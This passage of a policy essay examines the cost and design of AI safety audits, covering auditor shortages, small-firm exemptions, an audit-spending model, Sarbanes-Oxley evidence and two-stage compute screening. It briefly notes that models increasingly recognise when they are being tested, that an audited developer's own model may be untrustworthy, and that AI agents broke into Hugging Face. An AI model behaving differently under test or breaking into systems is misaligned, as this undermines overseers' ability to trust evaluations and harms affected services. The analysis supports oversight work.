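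Legislators have begun to allow for the shortage of auditors. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers need not hire a licensed verifier until a year after the Department of Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. The yearly audit has no such condition, so a large developer that couldn't find a competent auditor in time would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. California has passed laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a public registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The registry helps companies find auditors but doesn't train new ones. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a bill she is preparing would have the government do some of the work until there are enough private organisations.

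A shortage of evaluators affects developers unequally. The biggest developers can outbid everyone else, and evaluators who ration their time will prefer the models that seem most dangerous or that they can learn the most from. A mid-sized company may have $300,000 ready for an audit but be unable to find an evaluator.

### Whether audits entrench the largest companies

A common objection is that rules written for large companies end up protecting them from competition, because audits have fixed costs and auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues partly concede this, writing that small start-ups that cannot manage even a light audit might decide not to launch a product.

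Compliance costs can drive small firms out of a market. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applies to small firms as well as large ones, and a working paper cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* found that it led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. Most of those apps presumably cost far less to make than even a small language model, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI developers would give up.

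In August 2026, Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories were complaining about the government's voluntary framework, which officials have not published and only a handful of companies saw at the White House. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This would spare their developers a review, and some observers thought it could help companies trying to catch up. The laboratories feared instead that customers would come to prefer closed models the government had approved. Their complaints are good evidence that official approval can distort a market, but they do not show whether audits are expensive.

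Supporters of size thresholds reply that small developers are exempt, and this holds for the FRONTIER Act. A developer needs an auditor only if its AI spending averages about $330 million a year or more. A level 1 audit would cost such a developer less than 0.1% of its spending, and even a $5 million audit would cost at most about 1.5%. Its revenue could be as low as $17 million a year, but a company with so little revenue would already depend on investors' money.

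The EU's threshold gives less protection because it has no test of revenue or spending. The compliance cost The Future Society estimates would add 6% to the cost of a training run at that threshold. An exemption also doesn't help a laboratory whose customers want an auditor's approval, because it would have to volunteer for an audit and pay the same fixed cost as everyone else.

### Whether AI can make compliance cheaper

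Another reply is that AI will do much of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI agents will run evaluations, search for weaknesses in other models, watch for incidents, write legally required reports and correspond with regulators. Some costs would remain. Agents cannot guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period fixed by law, and some tests need people because they aim to find out what people would try.

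Automation would help small developers most, because the work it suits best is largely a fixed cost. The Future Society estimates that internal evaluation and paperwork make up 88% of the cost for a model of 10^24 FLOP. If agents did that work for a tenth of the price, the total would fall from €824,000 to about €173,000, or from half the cost of renting compute for the training run to 11%. The tenfold saving is illustrative, and the computing cost of long agent tests could reduce it.

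The outside examination is harder to automate. An auditor can use AI to read thousands of documents, but if the AI is the audited company's own model, the auditor has to consider whether it can be trusted. Interviewing staff and judging whether a safety case is convincing will probably need experienced people for some time.

Critics could also say that the promise of cheap compliance is an excuse to impose expensive rules too early. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* answers with "automatability triggers", under which a duty would take effect only once automation had brought the cost of compliance below a set level. Someone would have to measure that cost, and companies that disliked the duty would have a reason to overstate it. Applying the trigger to everyone would also excuse the richest developers from an audit they can already afford. It would make more sense to apply the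 duty to them at once and use the trigger to decide when smaller developers must comply.

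## How much auditing is worth its cost

The third premise is that extra auditing improves safety enough to justify its cost. This does not follow from a large developer's being able to pay easily for an expensive audit. There are no good measurements yet of how much harm AI audits prevent, so the premise rests mostly on economic theory and experience in other industries, especially finance.

### A simple model of audit spending

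The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let L be the expected harm from a developer's models without an audit, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Let a be the amount spent on the audit. The audit prevents a share of the harm equal to 1 − e^(−a/s), where e is about 2.718 and s is a constant that sets how quickly returns diminish. If s is $1 million, the first million dollars of auditing prevents 63% of the harm, and the second million prevents 63% of what remains. Returns probably diminish because auditors tend to find the most obvious problems first.

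The net gain to society is the harm prevented minus the cost of the audit:

L(1 − e^(−a/s)) − a

This gain is largest when the last dollar of auditing prevents exactly one dollar of harm. An extra dollar prevents (L/s)e^(−a/s) dollars of harm, and setting this equal to one gives the best amount to spend:

a* = s ln(L/s)

The formula applies when L is greater than s. Otherwise even the first dollar of auditing prevents less than a dollar of harm, and it is better to have no audit. With s at $1 million, the results are:

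| Expected harm without an audit | Best audit spending | Spending as a share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | 0% |
| $10 million | $2.3 million | 23% |
| $100 million | $4.6 million | 4.6% |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million | 0.7% |

The formula does not include the developer's budget, so two companies whose models carry the same expected harm need the same audit, even if one spent a hundred times as much on training. A budget is relevant only if it helps a regulator estimate the harm, and above a threshold it does not seem to help much.

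The best amount to spend on an audit also rises much more slowly than the expected harm. It only doubles when expected harm goes from $10 million to $100 million. If training cost also rose tenfold, a schedule proportional to training cost would multiply audit spending by ten. That would make sense if the difficulty of auditing also rose in proportion to training cost, because the best amount rises tenfold when L and s both do. Newer models do seem harder to audit, since they recognise tests more often, but there is no evidence that the difficulty rises so steeply.

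Less effective auditing can justify spending more or spending less. With $10 million of expected harm, raising s from $1 million to $3 million raises the best amount to spend from $2.3 million to $3.6 million, because auditors need more time to find the same problems. Raising s to $8 million lowers the best amount to $1.8 million, because each dollar prevents so little harm.

Regulators can only guess at L, but in the model, guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If they budget for $10 million of expected harm and the true figure is $100 million, society loses $6.7 million compared with the best audit. If they budget for $100 million and the true figure is $10 million, it loses $1.4 million. This is a reason to audit somewhat too much when the danger is unclear.

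The model assumes that enough auditing would prevent almost all harm. This is optimistic, because someone else has to fix the problems that auditors find. If audits could prevent at most half the harm, the best amount to spend on them would fall by $0.7 million in both the $10 million and the $100 million cases. The model's smooth curve also leaves out the minimum cost of a useful audit.

### When delay and lost developers justify a lighter audit

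An audit can also delay a model's release, which deprives society of some of the model's benefits. Suppose each dollar spent on auditing before release causes enough delay that users lose another nine dollars in benefits. It is then best to do no pre-release audit if the model's expected harm is $10 million, but still worth spending $2.3 million on one if the expected harm is $100 million. Delay is therefore a good reason for a lighter audit when a model is useful and not very dangerous, but a weaker reason when the expected harm is large.

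It also matters whether a lighter audit would shorten the delay. If a law imposes a fixed 30-day wait, halving the auditors' work doesn't get the model to users any sooner. The delay is then a reason to drop the wait or start the audit during training.

A company loses more from a delay than society does, because customers who wait for a new model can usually go on using an old one, and sales that go to a rival are not lost to society. The cost to society is greatest when no existing model can do the same work, such as finding a treatment for a disease.

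Fixed costs can also drive a useful developer out of business. Suppose a small company earns $2 million from a model that gives its users a further $3 million in benefits, but the expected harm is $10 million. Without an audit, the model does $5 million more harm than good. An audit costing $2.3 million would cut the expected harm to $1 million and leave society $1.7 million better off, but the company cannot pay for the audit out of its $2 million profit, so it withdraws the model.

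Society loses $1.7 million if the company leaves, but exempting it from the audit would cost society $5 million. The best solution is for someone else to pay part of the fee. If the expected harm were only $1 million, the audit would not be worth having, and a rule that drove the company out would waste $4 million of net benefits. A small budget therefore justifies an exemption only when the expected harm is also small.

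### The economics of exempting small firms

Economists call lighter regulatory requirements for smaller firms "tiering." Brock and Evans (1985) make the basic argument for it in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. They assume that regulators tax harmful side effects and that collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. They show that if compliance is relatively cheaper for large firms, tiering can make someone better off without making anyone worse off. AI audits fit this condition well because much of their cost is fixed.

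Their regulator, however, knows what kind of firm it is dealing with. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, assumes that the regulator sees only how much each firm produces and exempts firms below a set output. Regulation in his model reduces the harm from each unit of output but does not eliminate it. The most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply. A middle group cuts its output just enough to be exempt, and the least productive firms would produce less than the threshold anyway.

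Kaplow shows that the middle group's behaviour, usually treated as a defect of the rule, can be good or bad. A firm might make 100 units under regulation, each causing $1 of harm, but cut production to 60 units to escape regulation. Total harm then falls from $100 to $90 if each unregulated unit causes $1.50 of harm, but rises to $180 if each causes $3.

He shows that more expensive compliance does not necessarily justify a larger exemption. A firm that is just willing to shrink to qualify for the exemption gives up as much profit as it saves in compliance costs, so the net effect is the change in harm. If unregulated output is harmful enough, it can be best to have no exemption, however expensive compliance is. Some firms will then close, which is a benefit if they were doing more harm than good. These results show what is possible under certain conditions and do not establish that small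 AI developers should lose their exemptions.

Shrinking a training run to stay under a compute threshold is probably the harmful kind of avoidance. A developer that cut a planned run from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26 would lose about 0.07 points on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart. It would escape the duties that begin at 10^26 while keeping almost all of the model's abilities, including any dangerous ones. Similarly, Kaplow cites evidence that American production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality.

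Regulators could instead decide exemptions case by case. In *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues find that this can improve on an inflexible rule and may even reduce pollution, because the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply make more of the cuts. But this result assumes a benevolent and fully informed regulator. An AI regulator would often depend on the developer applying for the exemption to say how dangerous its model was.

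### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm's lack of money can also be a reason to regulate it more closely. A firm is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay all the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no financial reason to be careful.

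In his model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and ℓ is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. If a firm cares only about its average return and must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets of only y, it instead minimises x + p(x)y. When y is less than ℓ, the firm takes too little care, and when y is very small it takes none.

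Suppose that a start-up with $20 million and a company with $50 billion each have a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A $1 million precaution would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected harm. The large company would take the precaution because it would save $5 million in expected damages. The start-up can pay at most $20 million in damages, so it would save only $100,000 and has little financial reason to take the precaution.

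Exempting the start-up from an audit would remove outside scrutiny from the firm with the weaker incentive to be careful. This concern conflicts with the ability-to-pay argument. Kaplow notes the irony that economists often justify regulation by pointing to judgment-proof firms, while actual regulations often exempt them. But a small firm whose models could do little damage does not need an audit just because it is poor.

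Large firms can be judgment proof too. Shavell mentions spoiled food, drug side effects and radioactive releases as harms that could exceed even a large firm's assets. If an AI model caused $1 trillion of harm, a company with $50 billion could pay for only 5% of it. When the potential harm is that large, even the richest developers have too little financial incentive to be careful, which is a good reason to audit them as well.

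The problem is smaller when a firm that took proper care owes nothing, because modest spending on safety then removes the whole liability. That works only if courts can define proper care, and AI auditors do not yet have an agreed standard either.

Another remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which makes firms more careful if insurers can see their precautions and charge careless firms more. If insurers cannot see the precautions, insurance can make firms less careful, since they no longer risk even their own assets. An audit could give AI insurers some of the information they need. Shavell also considers requiring a minimum level of assets, but warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this may keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

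Compulsory safety measures, such as audits, work more directly because a firm must take them before it can operate. Their value depends on whether the regulator knows which measures to demand. A firm that complies can still ignore any remaining harm, so it may release too many risky models even if it passes every audit.

### What audits of financial controls cost and achieved

American finance has more than twenty years of experience with an audit rule that exempts small firms. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep financial reports accurate. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also check that assessment.

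The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the outside check for companies with less than $75 million of public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders). Congress permanently exempted these companies in 2010.

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows that small companies paid far more for audits in 2004, relative to their revenue, than large ones did. Among companies that filed reports on their controls, the median fee was 1.14% of revenue for those worth less than $75 million and 0.13% for those worth over $1 billion. Small companies also paid relatively more among those that did not file the reports, with medians of 0.79% and 0.07%. A rough comparison therefore suggests that the reports added about 0.35 percentage points for the smallest companies and 0.06 for the largest.

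Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment. Companies just above and just below it should be similar, except that those above had to comply first. Some might have lowered their float in 2004 to avoid the rule, so he corrected for this using their 2002 float, which predates the threshold. He found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small firms. An earlier version of his study found that small firms' audit fees doubled in their first year of compliance.

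The extra cost has since become much smaller. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. In an earlier study that the report cites, companies that lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007 paid over 50% more. Simpler auditing rules from 2007 and growing experience probably both helped reduce the extra cost, though the newer sample is too small to represent all companies.

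The benefits are harder to establish. Between 2014 and 2016, about 2.5% of the small exempt companies had to make a major correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had to comply. The exempt group excludes a separate category of mostly young companies, which had a rate of 4%. The similar rates might mean that the outside check achieved little, or that exempt companies have more errors that nobody discovers. Exempt companies also differ from larger ones in other ways.

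Another study in GAO's review looked at companies that later had to correct unreliable accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of these companies beforehand and approved them at the other 66%. Auditors with detailed standards and decades of practice therefore still miss a great deal. Audits may prevent more than a third of errors, though, because the study leaves out problems that companies fixed before they reached the accounts.

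Accounting Today reports on a study by Ettredge, Sherwood and Sun that found audit fees rose by an average of 107.8% for smaller companies covered by section 404(b) and 86.4% for large ones, but audits did not necessarily improve. A 2014 review of research on the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act reached no firm conclusion about whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs.

### How firms stay below a threshold

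The $75 million exemption also gave companies a reason to stay small. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008; final version 2009) measured how the difference between exempt companies and slightly larger ones that had to comply changed from 1999–2001, before the act, to 2003–2005. Using 6,946 yearly observations, it found that the rule raised exempt companies' chance of remaining below $75 million the following year by 8.5 percentage points.

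These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news in the quarter that ended on the day the SEC measured their float, which would tend to lower their share price and therefore the float. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders from a wasteful expense or themselves from scrutiny.

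Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, collected about 161,000 figures for public float from 1993 to 2015. Before the act, companies did not cluster below $75 million. Afterwards, there were 257 more observations just below that line than the 1,334 he would otherwise have expected. From this he estimated that companies near the threshold saw the outside check as costing them $4 million to $6 million over several years, net of its benefits.

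That is probably more than the auditor's fees. The rest could include staff time or managers' dislike of being examined, although the clustering remained when Dharmapala left out companies whose managers seemed to have the most to lose. An AI developer might also try to avoid an audit because of what it could reveal, even if the fee were trivial.

Researchers disagree about how much real damage such avoidance does. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found clustering below three thresholds, but concluded that companies mostly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations. This is less worrying than the reduced investment that Gao and colleagues found. Ewens and colleagues estimated the lasting cost of the disclosure and governance rules they studied at 4.1% of the median public company's market value. These costs explained only 7.4% of the fall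 after 2000 in the likelihood that a private, venture-backed company would go public. Most of that fall seems to have other causes, although businesses often blame regulation for it.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditing already resembles the early years of section 404, when a shortage of trained auditors pushed up fees. If AI audits follow the same course, they will cost more in the first year than in the long term. Starting with the developers most likely to cause serious harm would give auditors time to gain experience before they audited the others.

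Developers near an AI threshold will probably try to stay below it too, and they can do so more precisely, because a developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP while a company cannot fully control its share price. The fee alone gives a frontier developer little reason to do this, but the developer has more reason if crossing the threshold also brings a delay or a risk of embarrassing findings. Measuring size over a long period, as the FRONTIER Act does for revenue and spending, at least prevents a company from avoiding an audit by falling below the threshold on a single day.

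The case for exempting small firms is much stronger in finance than in AI. Outside shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares, so a company's public float caps the harm bad accounts can do to them. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the outside check only for companies with at least $2 billion of public float for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that this would exempt 80.8% of companies, which have only 6.5% of the total float, as Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports.

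Neither a training budget nor a company's value limits the harm an AI model can do. A model that was cheap to train could help someone start an epidemic, harming millions of people who had never bought anything from its developer. Iliev's finding about market value therefore applies poorly to AI audits. Investors receive much of the benefit of better accounts, so a fall in small firms' share prices is some evidence that section 404 cost those firms more than it was worth. But an AI audit mainly benefits outsiders, so a developer's share price could fall even if the audit were well worth having.

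Industries that can seriously harm outsiders are a better comparison on this point. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine audit systems, mostly in the United States. Government bodies were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was greater, the risks were less certain, and claims were more expensive to check. In aviation, for example, government bodies help design audits, collect evidence and judge the results. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government supervises them.

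Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their study describes who carries out audits but does not measure how well the audits work, so it cannot show how much auditing is enough.

AI has only a few frontier developers, so researchers lack the kind of data that finance gets from thousands of public companies and many corrected accounts. They could get a rough value for s by planting known problems in test models, giving audit teams different budgets, and counting how many problems each team finds. This would be safer than waiting for enough disasters to estimate how many an audit prevents.

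## Using compute to decide who is examined and test results to decide how deeply

The best amount to spend on an audit depends on how much harm a model could do, which its training budget predicts poorly. A two-stage design relies less on the budget. It uses compute or spending to select developers for review, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, and then uses evidence about the model to decide how deep the audit should go.

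### Why the California experts would combine measures

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (its headcount, say), the cost of the model, the model's test results, or its impact, such as how many people use it. Lawmakers should start with whichever kind fits their purpose. Headcount or revenue suits an exemption meant to protect start-ups, but a law against AI-assisted cyberattacks should use a threshold based on how well models find security flaws.

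The experts advise against using any cost measure alone. Models that handle text, images or video need very different amounts of compute, and any measure needs frequent revision as algorithms improve. Distillation and synthetic data make training costs harder to measure, and developers are shifting compute from training models to running them. The experts still prefer compute to money or dataset size, which are harder to compare between developers. They think it works best as a cheap first filter.

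Test results and user numbers are closer than training compute to the harm a law is meant to prevent, but a developer has them only after training or release. The developer of an open model may never know how many people use it. This is a good argument for examining models in stages, because a rule can use each measure as it becomes available. Outsiders can also repeat a test, while checking a compute figure requires access to someone's records.

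### From notification to relief

No jurisdiction appears to use the full design. One version would begin when a developer tells an agency that it plans a training run above the compute threshold. Duties that cannot wait for test results, such as protecting the weights from theft, would start then.

Developers might not notify honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The California experts cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few reported that it did.

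Once the model is trained, evaluators would spend perhaps a few weeks on a standard set of tests for hacking, dangerous biology and the ability to work without supervision. They would run the tests with the safeguards off to see what the model can do, and again with them on to see how easily an attacker could get around them.

The next steps would depend on the test results. If a model is good at hacking but its safeguards hold, auditors could concentrate on how the developer monitors misuse and protects the weights. If the safeguards fail, or the developer plans to publish the weights, auditors would need broader access and more time before release. If the model shows neither dangerous abilities nor weak safeguards, the developer would only have to report incidents and notify the agency of its next large training run.

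Relief would have to expire because a model can gain new abilities from further training, better tools or more compute during use. None of the threshold rules that Ansari compares imposes a duty based on compute during use.

The EU has parts of this system. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified the Commission about it, according to *AI Act Documents*. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. But the extra duties either apply to a model or do not, so its test results do not determine how deeply anyone audits it.

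An invented example shows what screening might save. Suppose 100 models cross the threshold and 10 are dangerous enough to need a $2 million audit. Auditing all 100 costs $200 million. Screening them first costs $100,000 each, or $10 million. If the screening catches nine of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90, auditors carry out 27 deep audits for $54 million, bringing the total to $64 million.

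That saves $136 million but misses one dangerous model. The saving is worthwhile only if a deep audit of that model would have prevented less than $136 million of expected harm. Screening would also cut the number of deep audits by almost three-quarters, which may matter more than the money while experienced auditors are scarce.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Someone still has to decide which test results are bad enough to require action. Companies currently decide this for themselves, and their rules differ. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model's cyber abilities as "High", added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one, but Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber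 threshold.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this case to argue for common minimum thresholds. For misuse, they propose expected harm as the unit. They multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI.

To use made-up numbers, if there are 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the harm is $50 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 10%, the harm rises to $150 million, so the model adds $100 million. A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. If restricting it to vetted customers cuts harmful use to a tenth, the added harm falls to $10 million.

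To estimate the harm from real cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, unrestricted paid access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its unrestricted level to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

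These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and have no data behind the multipliers for release. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, although AI defences are probably most useful against phishing and other low-skill attacks, which account for 73% of the added harm. Removing all of those attacks would still leave about $18 billion of added harm. The $1 billion benchmark is also an awkward comparison, because state laws apply it to a single incident, while the estimate is a total across many small ones.

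Anterola and colleagues could not produce a number for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If AI raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles, but it stays below 1% if another stage, such as producing a usable weapon, has a 1% chance. The later stages matter most, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them. For AI that automates AI research, they do not use expected harm and would instead watch for a break in the trend of AI progress.

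Estimates this rough may be good enough to decide how deeply to audit an AI model, though not whether a company should release it. In the simple model of audit spending, an agency that misjudged expected harm by a factor of ten would set the audit budget only $2.3 million too high or too low.

### Verification in California

California is testing a looser version of the same idea. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies know most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design their precautions and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check what they say.

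The checking relies mainly on the safety frameworks, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 requires. The reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours when an incident threatens death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

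Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Although the group advocates stricter rules, its description is fair. Officials can learn where to look from a quarterly summary, but the law does not provide for anyone to examine the model.

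Singer and colleagues agree that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents. They also stress choices the state must make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to investigate first. Detailed frameworks matter for any later audit, because an auditor can hardly check a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

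California's SB 813 provides for certified independent verifiers by 2028, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that go much further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations are still proposals, and they would require independent testing of every company rather than use a first test to decide which companies need more testing.

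METR's recent investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, indicates how much the deeper stage can cost. The investigation used $400,000 worth of model output, and Stan reports that OpenAI paid for it. Even without salaries, that is more than the estimated price of a whole level 1 audit.

### A cheap, capable model and a costly, harmless one

Two hypothetical models show where the designs go wrong. A small company trains the cheap model by distilling a stronger one, spending $5 million and using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cheap model is good at hacking, and the company publishes its weights. The costly model takes $500 million and about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It is a general-purpose model that is very good at translating and summarising but poor at hacking and biology. The threshold for the two-stage design is 10^25 FLOP.

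| Design | Cheap, capable model | Costly, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit budget of 0.1% of training cost | $5,000, too little for any audit | $500,000, mostly wasted |
| Two stages, entry by compute only | Never enters | $100,000 screening, then relief |
| Two stages, and the agency can call in any model | Screened once the agency notices it | $100,000 screening, then relief |

The cost-based schedule assigns the wrong level of scrutiny to both models. The two-stage design corrects the less serious mistake, saving $400,000 on the harmless model, but repeats the more serious one because the other model falls below the compute threshold. Most of the design's advantage therefore depends on the power to call in models below that threshold.

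Real models are less clear-cut than these. Grok 4 is far from harmless, but Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any other model and that people did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals. At the other end, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived them from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The $1,000 was the cost of running the model, which may have been expensive to train.

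That test also shows how an agency might notice a model that nobody had reported to it, since anyone can examine an open model without its developer's help. Open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the agency could also prepare in advance. It would still be too late to withdraw the weights, whereas a cheap closed model is easier to stop, though harder to find.

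The EU's law lets the Commission select a model for examination on several grounds, including benchmark results, dataset size, and reach, for example 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

### What screening can miss

A short test can miss a capability by chance. A model that completes an attack in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a screening. It would take 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At $168 an attempt, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000, which is low enough that stopping at ten is hard to justify.

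Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once the lower end of a confidence interval for its rate of completing The Last Ones is above zero. They intend this to keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but with the interval they name, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Requiring two or three successes, or a minimum rate, would work better.

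They are right to fix the computing budget in advance, because a developer that could choose the budget could choose a low one and pass. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Other failures are harder to fix with more attempts. Evaluators may not know the best way to draw an ability out, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. These mistakes affect every deep audit that depends on the screening. A safer rule would give all covered developers a level 1 audit, use the screening only to add to it, and pick a few models at random for a deep audit regardless of their results.

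If officials have discretion over how deeply to audit, a company may finish a $500 million training run without knowing whether its audit will take weeks or many months, whereas under a fixed schedule it would know before training what audit to expect. Officials could also go easy on a popular company or be harsh on an unpopular one. Publishing in advance which test results lead to which audit would solve much of this, though the test tasks themselves would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

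### How a first-stage threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training runs grow and methods improve. Larger runs are a reason to raise it, because it comes to cover more models that are far behind the leaders. But better methods allow models to reach dangerous abilities with less compute than the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. If methods become six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take less than even the European threshold within two years.

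Two forecasts indicate how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds could grow. The ranges from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* are 90% confidence intervals. Those from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) are based on a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
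| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The forecasts broadly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right because both rely on Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base model. An agency that screened each version separately would have more work than these forecasts imply.

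Actual counts of large models are incomplete. In April 2025 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Epoch AI later listed 33 above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out, but the newest entries date from mid-2025, and there appears to be no more recent public count. The list and Epoch AI's separate estimate for Grok 4 give three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI had forecast about ten by 2026, so either growth was slower than expected or developers trained more such models without disclosing their compute.

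Outsiders cannot measure training compute much more accurately than this. Epoch AI grades only nine of the 33 estimates as precise. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24, and so put the model above the EU's threshold when it was actually below.

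In a two-stage design, a threshold that covers too many models does little harm. Screening all 165 models forecast for 2028 would cost $16.5 million at $100,000 each. It is better to start with a low threshold, because the second stage cannot catch models that a high threshold excludes from screening.

### Fixed, relative and revised thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan around, but within a few years it can fall far below the compute used in the largest training runs. EU lawmakers chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By then, the largest known run had used fifty times the threshold.

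A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute would include a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That number would suit a small group of auditors well.

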